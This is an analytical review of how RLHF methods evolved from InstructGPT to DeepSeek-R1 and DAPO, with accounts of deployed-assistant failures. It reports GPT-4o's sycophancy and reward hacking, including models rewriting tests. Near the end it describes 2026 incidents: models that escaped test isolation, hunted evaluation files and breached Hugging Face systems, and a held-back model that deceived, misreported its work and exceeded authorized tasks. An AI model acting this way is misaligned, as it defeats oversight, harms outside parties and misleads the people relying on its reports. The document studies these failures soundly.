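*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better RLHF could solve from fundamental ones that require an approach beyond RLHF. The paper classes mistakes caused by limited time or attention as solvable. Its fundamental problems include people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks, the possibility of misleading them, the exploitation of imperfect reward models, and the difficulty of representing a diverse society with a single reward.

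The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues faced both kinds of problem. They were short of time, and the model had learned to exploit how they judged. Paying for longer reviews would address only the shortage of time.

Assisted evaluation, an attempt to go beyond ordinary RLHF, also has limits. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that some questions may not break down into easier ones. Judging a plan to address climate change could require economic forecasts, which could require forecasts of the climate.

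### OpenAI's plan and the Superalignment team

OpenAI had made assisted evaluation part of its official strategy. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu described three stages: training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate, and eventually training models to do alignment research themselves. InstructGPT was an example of training with human feedback, and the book summaries and critiques were early work on helping people evaluate.

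In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it and moved its work into other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products, and he joined Anthropic.

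The CriticGPT paper appeared shortly afterwards. McAleese and colleagues present it as joint work of the Superalignment team's scalable oversight group, and according to a footnote, Leike did the work while at OpenAI. They wrote that typical people could already no longer consistently evaluate language models' outputs without help. They regarded critiques as the first step of a longer process in which further models would help people judge the critics, but they did not know when those models would become necessary.

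## What published training reports of later assistants show

The summarization method used a learned reward model, PPO, a KL penalty and fresh human comparisons. Most of the assistants described in training reports between 2022 and 2024 still learned from a reward model and human comparisons. From 2025, developers often used neither when training assistants in mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers.

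### Assistants trained on human comparisons

Anthropic kept all four parts in 2022 but relied less on the KL penalty than on new data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes PPO with a KL coefficient of only 0.001, so a divergence of 100 lowers the reward by 0.1 points. The researchers suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. About once a week, they collected comparisons of their latest models' responses and retrained both the reward model and the policy.

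They also tested for overoptimization by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and running PPO against one of the two. At first both models' scores rose together, but later the unused model's scores fell behind. This test can reveal errors that come from one half of the data but, like an ensemble, it can't reveal a bias that all the labelers share.

OpenAI did not always use PPO in its own products. According to its *Model index for researchers*, it trained text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, only by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This is similar to best-of-N sampling with people in place of the reward model, followed by fine-tuning on the best outputs. OpenAI did use PPO, with a reward model, to train text-davinci-003, released in November 2022. The index doesn't mention a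 KL penalty or how often OpenAI collected new comparisons.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gave a much fuller account of Meta's chat model. The researchers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They used the safety score when a prompt was likely to draw an unsafe answer or when that score was low, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Labelers supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, which included responses from the newest version of the model. For the early versions, the researchers fine-tuned on the best of several sampled responses. They added PPO, with a KL penalty, only toward the end.

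A year later Meta replaced PPO with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and did better at following instructions. Meta still trained a reward model, which it used to pick the best of several responses for supervised fine-tuning, and still collected new comparisons in each of six rounds. DPO has no separate KL penalty. Its coefficient β fixes the balance between optimization and distance from the reference model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

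With *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published an openly documented training recipe. They also used DPO, but most of their comparisons came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They then ran PPO with a KL penalty on tasks where a program could check the result. They used a reward model only to initialize the value network, not to score the answers. The 2020 experiments had also initialized the value network from a reward model.

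### GRPO

PPO's value network takes up about as much memory as the policy. It also has a hard job, since it must predict the final score partway through an answer. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced it with an average. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

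$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which says how much better or worse than expected an answer was. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the policy writes four answers, and a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0:

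| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | |

Rare successes get a large boost and rare failures a large penalty. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the policy learns nothing from that question.

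Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. Scores of 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. That does no harm when the reward marks an answer as right or wrong, but with a learned reward model it can turn a meaningless difference of 0.1 into a strong signal. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics questions, describes a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

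GRPO's main advantage over PPO is practical. DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at the usual setting of λ, a parameter that controls how far PPO relies on its value network, but it came close to GRPO after the researchers tuned λ. DeepSeek preferred GRPO because it needs neither the tuning nor a value network.

Shao and colleagues also changed how the KL penalty works. InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss, in this form:

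$$\rho - \log\rho - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi^{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the reference gives a token twice the policy's probability, InstructGPT's formula produces −0.69, a small bonus, while the new formula produces 0.31 and is never negative. Both estimate the same KL divergence, because $\rho$ averages 1 over tokens sampled from the policy, so the extra terms average to zero.

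The change matters more for long answers, because PPO's penalty adds up over tokens. DeepSeek's researchers thought this could discourage long reasoning. A policy with an average log-ratio of 0.35 per token, like the larger summarization policy's, would reach a total of 3,500 over 10,000 tokens. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty would be 70 points, while the reward for a correct answer might be 1. GRPO, as Shao and colleagues defined it, averages the penalty over the tokens, so length alone does not increase it.

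*DeepSeekMath* otherwise stays close to the 2020 approach. It describes the KL penalty as the standard way to limit overoptimization and sets the coefficient at 0.04. The reward still came from a learned model, but the researchers trained it on whether answers were correct rather than on human preferences. They worried that an old reward model might not be good enough to supervise a newer policy, so in one version they kept training it on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% older data, and updated the reference model to the latest policy each time. Stiennon and colleagues had described the same repeated cycle, but with human labelers. DeepSeek also used GRPO with a KL term for its general model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

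### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer instead of predicting whether a person would like it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues describe using such rewards for problems with definite answers. For mathematics problems, the model puts its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the correct one. For programming problems, a program runs the model's code on a set of tests.

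DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with no supervised fine-tuning and no learned reward model. It kept only reinforcement learning from the three steps in the summarization method. The reward depended on an answer's correctness and format but not on the reasoning that led to it. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

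DeepSeek's researchers said they avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. Both reasons stem from the exploitation of reward models, which the 2020 experiments had measured. Stiennon and colleagues responded with a penalty and new comparisons, while DeepSeek removed the reward model wherever it could.

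DeepSeek did keep a KL penalty, but a much looser one. The coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so the reference changed about 25 times. A moving reference slows the policy's drift but, unlike a frozen one, puts no fixed limit on how far the policy can go. The researchers expected long training to take the policy far from its starting point and wanted to balance exploration against stability.

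DeepSeek's researchers also relaxed PPO's limit on how much an update can change a token's probability. InstructGPT's limit was 20% in either direction. In the first reinforcement learning stage for the released DeepSeek-R1 model, the limit took effect only after a token's probability had increased elevenfold, and decreases were effectively unlimited. The researchers found that a tighter limit kept too many tokens from contributing to learning.

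### Why some teams removed the KL penalty

Two months after DeepSeek's report, Yu, Zhang and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong dropped the penalty altogether in *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a modified version of GRPO. They considered the penalty unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to change a great deal, whereas ordinary RLHF adjusts a model's behavior without taking it far from where it began.

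Verifiable rewards affect the penalty's two original purposes differently. Keeping outputs familiar to the reward model matters much less when a program checks a final number against the correct one, because unfamiliar wording doesn't make the check less accurate.

The other purpose was to keep the policy's outputs varied, which remained a problem. In early runs by Yu and colleagues, the answers in some groups became nearly identical. They traced this partly to the limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to 1. Raising the upper limit to 28% let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further and kept the answers more varied.

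Yu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model reached 50% on AIME 2024 with all their changes, compared with 30% with their plain version of GRPO. They give no figure for the effect of removing the KL penalty, though they report how much accuracy rose as they added each of five other changes. Their result shows that training can work without the penalty, but it doesn't show that removing it helped.

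Later reports give other reasons for dropping the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), which trains on very long outputs, simply follows *DAPO*. *Aryabhata 2* removed the penalty because the policy and the reference model would not both fit in the memory of its two GPUs. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) observes that many recent projects leave the penalty out and attributes this to clipping, the limit on each update. Clipping doesn't restrict how far the policy moves in total, so this is a weak reason if the penalty is meant to do that. Lack of memory is a good reason for a small team to do without the penalty, but it doesn't show whether the penalty is useful.

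*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also provides some evidence for keeping the KL penalty. In its experiments, GRPO broke down without the penalty when rewards were rare and came only at the end, and its error increased as training went on. These models were trained from scratch, so there was no SFT model to serve as a reference, and the penalty instead held them near the policy that had just generated the answers. The result supports using the penalty to stabilize repeated updates on the same answers, but it does not test the 2020 method of keeping the policy near a fixed SFT model throughout training.

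*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes a different measure of distance to keep answers from becoming too alike. The usual KL penalty is largest when a policy writes text that the reference model would rarely write. Reversing the two models in the formula penalizes the policy when it stops writing text that the reference often writes, which protects variety more directly. Researchers can therefore drop the original penalty and still use a reference model.

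### Checkers can be exploited too

The argument for removing the safeguard depends on the checker measuring what developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* disputes this because a checker usually sees only the final result, so careful reasoning and a lucky guess can earn the same reward. Models that use software tools may have more ways to exploit the checker, such as rewriting the tests for their code.

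Checking only a final number can reward a wrong answer, as a problem from the *DAPO* dataset shows. The original answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. To make checking easier, the researchers asked for the sum of the three whole numbers in it, which is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. A model that wrongly arrived at $12 - \sqrt{6}$ would also get 12 + 1 + 6 = 19 and receive full reward. Multiple-choice questions are even easier to get right by accident. DeepSeek trained on 22,000 science questions with between four and eight options, and a random guess among four is right a quarter of the time. When a guess was right, GRPO would reinforce whatever reasoning came before it.

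The failure was more serious in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, where training on the two easiest tests made wrong programs more convincing. Those tests checked the code accurately but not thoroughly enough. DeepSeek tried to avoid such gaps in the programming problems it used to prepare examples for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier DeepSeek model generated candidate tests, and the researchers kept those that accepted correct programs and caught mistakes in incorrect ones. This method can only confirm that the tests catch the mistakes in the programs the researchers had.

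A checker that awards only 0 or 1 can't give rare outputs enormous scores, but the old KL penalty could still be too weak to prevent cheating. Suppose the reference model would cheat a test in a particular way once in a million answers. A policy that always cheated this way would have a KL divergence of $\log(10^6)$, or about 14. At InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the penalty would be only 0.28 points, so a policy that could not otherwise solve the problem would gain by cheating. A coefficient of 0.1 would raise the penalty to 1.4 points, enough to outweigh the reward, but it would also discourage legitimate ways of reasoning that the reference model seldom used.

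Removing the penalty therefore seems reasonable when the check is exact and covers everything that matters. If the check is only partial, improving it would be better than restoring the penalty at its old strength.

Training reward can also be a misleading measure of progress even when the checker scores each answer correctly. Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on their training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on separate problems. They interpreted this as overfitting, meaning that the policy had learned something too specific to the training problems.

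### AI feedback, principles and rubrics

No program can check whether a poem is good or a piece of advice is helpful. For these tasks, developers have kept learned rewards but increasingly replaced the human labelers behind them with models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare responses for harmlessness according to short principles, while people still compared them for helpfulness. A rubric is more specific than these principles because it lists what a grader should look for in a particular kind of answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using models to classify some of GPT-4's responses according to rubrics written by people, and using the results as an extra reward.

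*DeepSeek-R1* reports using DeepSeek-V3 instead of human labelers to compare pairs of responses for training its helpfulness reward model. The researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3 to write its own answer first, then correct mistakes in the two responses and consider whether they were helpful, relevant and concise. It compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers averaged the results. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs, almost the same number as OpenAI's published Reddit comparisons.

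DeepSeek's researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference between the two scores, but in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues found that even labels marked as low-confidence were worth including. DeepSeek's choice may suit AI judgments better, but the report doesn't compare results with and without the discarded pairs. Averaging four judgments also can't remove the judge's consistent biases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy trained on AI feedback can learn to produce whatever another model rates highly, including errors that model misses.

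DeepSeek addressed the known problem of length bias by balancing the dataset so that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths. It also scored only the final part of each response for helpfulness, leaving out the reasoning. However, the reward model was trained on text of up to 8,192 tokens and then used to score responses with no explicit length limit, so some responses could in principle be longer than any in its training data.

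DeepSeek used a model to judge pairs of responses, which had been the central task for labelers in 2020, but people still did plenty of other work. They rewrote some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a model used their versions as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. They also checked the reasoning that a model had produced for writing and other everyday requests, and created supervised examples for tasks with no reliable reward.

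Developers turned some human preferences into simple rules. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but made the model slightly worse at programming.

### How long DeepSeek trained against preferences

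In the last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek included its preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The researchers explain that longer training against the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces programming problems.

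*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover newer models, suggests another explanation, that preference rewards became feasible only once earlier stages had made the model's reasoning secure. That may also be true, but it is the survey's interpretation, and DeepSeek gave a different reason for stopping after 400 steps.

The short stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to general instructions, from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test with harder prompts, from 75.6 to 92.3. Its Codeforces rating also rose, so the researchers apparently stopped before the damage they had seen in the other run. But AI models judge both general tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had made the training comparisons using ArenaHard's prompt format, so part of the ArenaHard gain may reflect a better fit to this style of judging.

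### The methods compared

In the table below, "not stated" means the report leaves out that detail. Each date is the report's date or, for OpenAI's two models, the model's release date.

| Model | Date | Learned reward model | Main training method | KL penalty | Fresh human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant | April 2022 | Yes | PPO | Yes, 0.001 | Yes, about weekly |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | None described | Imitation of top-rated outputs | None described | Ratings instead |
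| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Yes | PPO | Not stated | Not stated |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Yes, two | Best-of-N, then PPO | Yes | Yes, weekly |
| DeepSeekMath | February 2024 | Yes, from checked answers | GRPO | Yes, 0.04 | No |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Yes, to select outputs | DPO | Implicit in DPO | Yes, each round |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Only to start the value network | DPO, then PPO | Yes | Mostly AI comparisons |
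| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Yes | GRPO | Yes | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | No | GRPO | Yes, 0.001, moving reference | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | For general tasks | GRPO | Yes, 0.001, moving reference | AI comparisons for helpfulness |
| DAPO | March 2025 | No | Modified GRPO | No | No |
| Aryabhata 2 | May 2026 | No, scores for accuracy and format | Modified GRPO | No | None in the reward |

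Anthropic's assistant and the Llama models had to handle general requests, while *DeepSeekMath*, *DAPO* and *Aryabhata 2* concern problems whose answers can be checked. Human comparisons disappear from the later rows partly because of this change of task. DeepSeek-R1 is the most informative case because it had to do both, and its training still used a learned reward for general requests.

### Precautions against overoptimization

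The 2020 result suggests three precautions: asking people to judge outputs during training, updating the reward model, and stopping before quality falls. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta with Llama 2 did the most to follow them. Both regularly collected human comparisons of new models and used them to update the reward model and check whether people still liked the results. Meta also used held-out prompts to decide when to stop PPO runs early, and checked its rewards against a separate reward model. It saw no sign that the two models' scores were diverging and thought the regular updates might be why.

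DeepSeek stopped training early and explained why, but it based the decision on a programming score. A drop in that score shows that the model is getting worse at programming, but people might dislike its answers well before the drop, or might still like them after it. The human preferences in the report come from Chatbot Arena, where users ranked DeepSeek-R1 joint first in a style-adjusted ranking about a week after its release. That ranking is good evidence about the finished model, but it came too late to guide training.

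Yu and colleagues had no learned preference reward to overoptimize. They recommend watching the length of answers, accuracy on separate problems and how varied the policy's choices are. They also penalized answers longer than 16,384 tokens, with a penalty that rose linearly to 1 point at 20,480 tokens. The summarization project had similarly limited length, with a cap of 48 tokens.

OpenAI's description of text-davinci-003 mentions none of these precautions, but it appeared in the company's model index, which was a short guide for researchers and not a training report. OpenAI may well have taken some of them, since many of the people who discovered the problem worked there.

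### What the leading companies leave out

The companies behind the most widely used assistants disclose the least about how they trained them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* confirms that OpenAI used RLHF but withholds details of the training method, citing competition and safety. It doesn't say whether OpenAI used a KL penalty, how strong any penalty was, or how often OpenAI updated its reward model. The detailed reports come mostly from groups that release their models openly, which may make different choices. For example, a team with two graphics processors has a reason to drop the reference model to save memory, which a company with a large data center doesn't need to do.

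Even a detailed report can leave out something important. When Yu and colleagues first ran plain GRPO, they reached 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same pretrained model. Other groups had similar trouble, and Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details. The reports are good evidence that the methods in the table can produce capable models, but weaker evidence about which choices made those models capable. They also don't show how common each choice is among the assistants most people use.

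## What reports from deployed assistants show

Companies sometimes publish accounts of what went wrong with one of their assistants. These accounts can show that a known failure reached users and how the company's checks missed it. Because companies choose which failures to describe, readers can't use the accounts to estimate how often such failures happen. The accounts also seldom isolate the effect of one part of the training, since a product update usually changes several things at once. OpenAI has published several of them, so readers can compare the problems it warned about in 2020 with later failures in its own products.

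### ChatGPT's long answers

In its announcement of ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. Labelers, whom OpenAI called AI trainers, wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. To collect comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the chatbot with PPO and repeated the process several times.

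OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as reminders that it was a language model. It attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive and to "well-known over-optimization issues". It cited the 2020 summarization paper and the paper by Gao and colleagues, which had appeared the month before. John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who wrote that paper with Gao, worked on ChatGPT, as did Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike from the earlier projects.

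The two causes need different fixes. If trainers really do prefer long answers, a reward model that favors length is predicting their choices correctly, and new comparisons will only confirm the preference. The problem is then that users may want shorter replies than trainers do. Overoptimization can produce answers that even the trainers would dislike, and new comparisons can correct that. The announcement shows that OpenAI recognized the 2020 problem in its product, but the company published no measurements of how much each cause contributed to the wordiness.

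The announcement also relates to the second warning, about outputs that people can't judge. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no "source of truth". The reward depended on trainers' rankings, so a false answer that convinced them could receive as high a reward as a true one. (Verifiable rewards later supplied such a source for mathematics and code.) Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Demonstrations could also mislead the model, because trainers wrote them from their own knowledge, but the right response depends on what the model knows.

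### What changed in GPT-4o's rewards

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and, three days later, in much more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), an independent developer, called the first account relatively thin and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

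OpenAI said the update also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medication. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. These examples show how serious the problem could be, but not how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users encountered it.

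OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, it fine-tuned a pretrained model on good responses written by people or existing models, then ran reinforcement learning with several reward signals, of which human preference was only one. The signals rewarded answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and for being liked by users.

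The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory (the information ChatGPT stores about a user). Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes give higher ratings to agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

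A small example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the original reward puts an honest answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the balance by 0.6 points toward flattery:

| Changes included | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Either one alone | 0.4 |
| Both | −0.2 |

In tests of each change alone, the honest answer would still score higher. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by only 0.2 points, but strong optimization can greatly amplify a small lead. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the best policy under a KL penalty would multiply the odds of the flattering answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. OpenAI published neither the weights of its signals nor the size of any KL penalty, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

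Users' ratings are a proxy for what OpenAI wants, much as the reward model was in 2020, and training on them made the assistant worse. But the 2020 experiment kept the reward fixed, whereas OpenAI changed it in 2025. OpenAI didn't report whether less training on the same signals would have produced a good model, so the new reward may have been wrong from the start.

OpenAI's two accounts also differ on whether the thumbs ratings were new. The first describes them as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second presents them as an additional reward signal added in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but it didn't explain the difference.

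Thumbs ratings are also less controlled evidence than the 2020 comparisons, which came from trained and supervised labelers. A ChatGPT user rates an answer to their own message, without instructions, and only if they choose to. OpenAI considered a thumbs-down informative because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user may give one because the answer is correct or because it pleases them.

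### Why the update passed its checks

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
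| Expert testing | Hands-on impressions of its behavior | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No result reported |

None of these checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

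OpenAI did ask people directly, as the 2020 result suggests doing, and they approved. But the A/B test counted thumbs ratings, which had also become part of the training reward. If those ratings favored flattery, flattery would tend to score well in both training and the test, much as a gold reward model can share a proxy's errors.

This case also only loosely matches the 2020 experiments. Labelers disliked the overoptimized summaries as soon as they read them, while a flattering reply can be pleasant to read and cause harm later. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In that respect, the case is closer to the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy. But their evaluators were short of time, while ChatGPT's users probably understood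 the replies well enough but had reasons to enjoy them.

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well and spent time talking with each new model. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few subjective doubts against good test results. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

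The summarization researchers had also compared their own judgments with those of the people supplying the data, after discovering in 2019 that the two groups applied different standards. When expert testers and users seemed to disagree in 2025, OpenAI sided with the users. In OpenAI's defense, the testers' warning was vague. OpenAI called their sessions "vibe checks" and reported no agreement rate or score to show how strong their doubts were. It also didn't report how often testers had felt similar unease about updates that turned out well. If they often had, blocking every update that felt slightly off would have stopped many good ones.

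### The withdrawal and the new release rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could tell from user feedback and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

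OpenAI's first announced remedies were to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users more control over the assistant's personality. Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure than an immediate rating, but it is still a proxy and takes longer to collect.

In its second account, OpenAI went further and promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would give hands-on testing more weight. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it had expected little change.

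The promise to let qualitative evidence block a launch is closest to the 2020 lesson, because it lets a person's direct judgment overrule a favorable number. But it was only a promise, and it's impossible to tell from OpenAI's account whether the new rules would have stopped the April update.

### A later update that flattered less

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT. According to Infobae, the company wanted shorter and less flattering answers, and it had addressed both problems before. In OpenAI's own safety report, the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model.

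On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, the average answer became about 12% shorter, and scores fell on every version of the test:

| Test | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

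The new version's score on MentalHealthBench, a test about mental health situations, has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's score had a similar standard error and the errors were independent, the drop is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Infobae relays a complaint from Mixed, a website about AI, that OpenAI gave no comparative results for the reduction in flattery. The public therefore knows more about what the update made worse than about what it improved. OpenAI did disclose the losses, in line with its 2025 promise to list known limitations. These figures don't show whether the extra errors came from training the model to be brief, training it to flatter less, or something else in the update.

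### Reward hacking in the July 2026 incident

OpenAI now trains its models on much besides human comparisons, including long tasks with software tools that automated graders score. When a model exploits one of these graders, that is evidence for the general lesson about proxies, but it doesn't test the method that InstructGPT inherited.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies reward hacking as a main cause, because the models were looking for solutions online instead of solving their tasks. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model chiefly responsible and found that attempts to search for hidden files or evaluation code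 had become more frequent during the run, and that training had then reinforced them. OpenAI thought this may have contributed to what the model did in July.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident. On such tasks, the models had little chance of raising their reward by doing better work, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

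The models also reasoned about how the grader worked. Some read a public description of the test, which said that passing required both the correct answer and the intended solution. Most already had the correct answer by cheating, but they kept working because they had concluded that the answer alone would not be enough. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check for the intended solution, so the extra work did not raise their scores.

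Unlike the policies in the 2020 experiment, the models in July reasoned about the reward and pursued a mistaken idea of it, so the incident is not another point on the 2020 curve.

OpenAI could have intervened earlier. One of its teams had noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings, though the article relies on OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

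OpenAI has since connected this monitoring to automatic alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers had proposed giving labelers a similar power. The company is also expanding its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

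### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, internal tests led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them. OpenAI later confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back the model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

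OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results on alignment tests, whereas favorable numbers had outweighed testers' doubts about GPT-4o. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as grounds for blocking a launch, so the decision is consistent with the new rules, though OpenAI may have made it for other reasons as well. These faults were also easier to catch because OpenAI was already measuring them, whereas in 2025 it had no release test for sycophancy.

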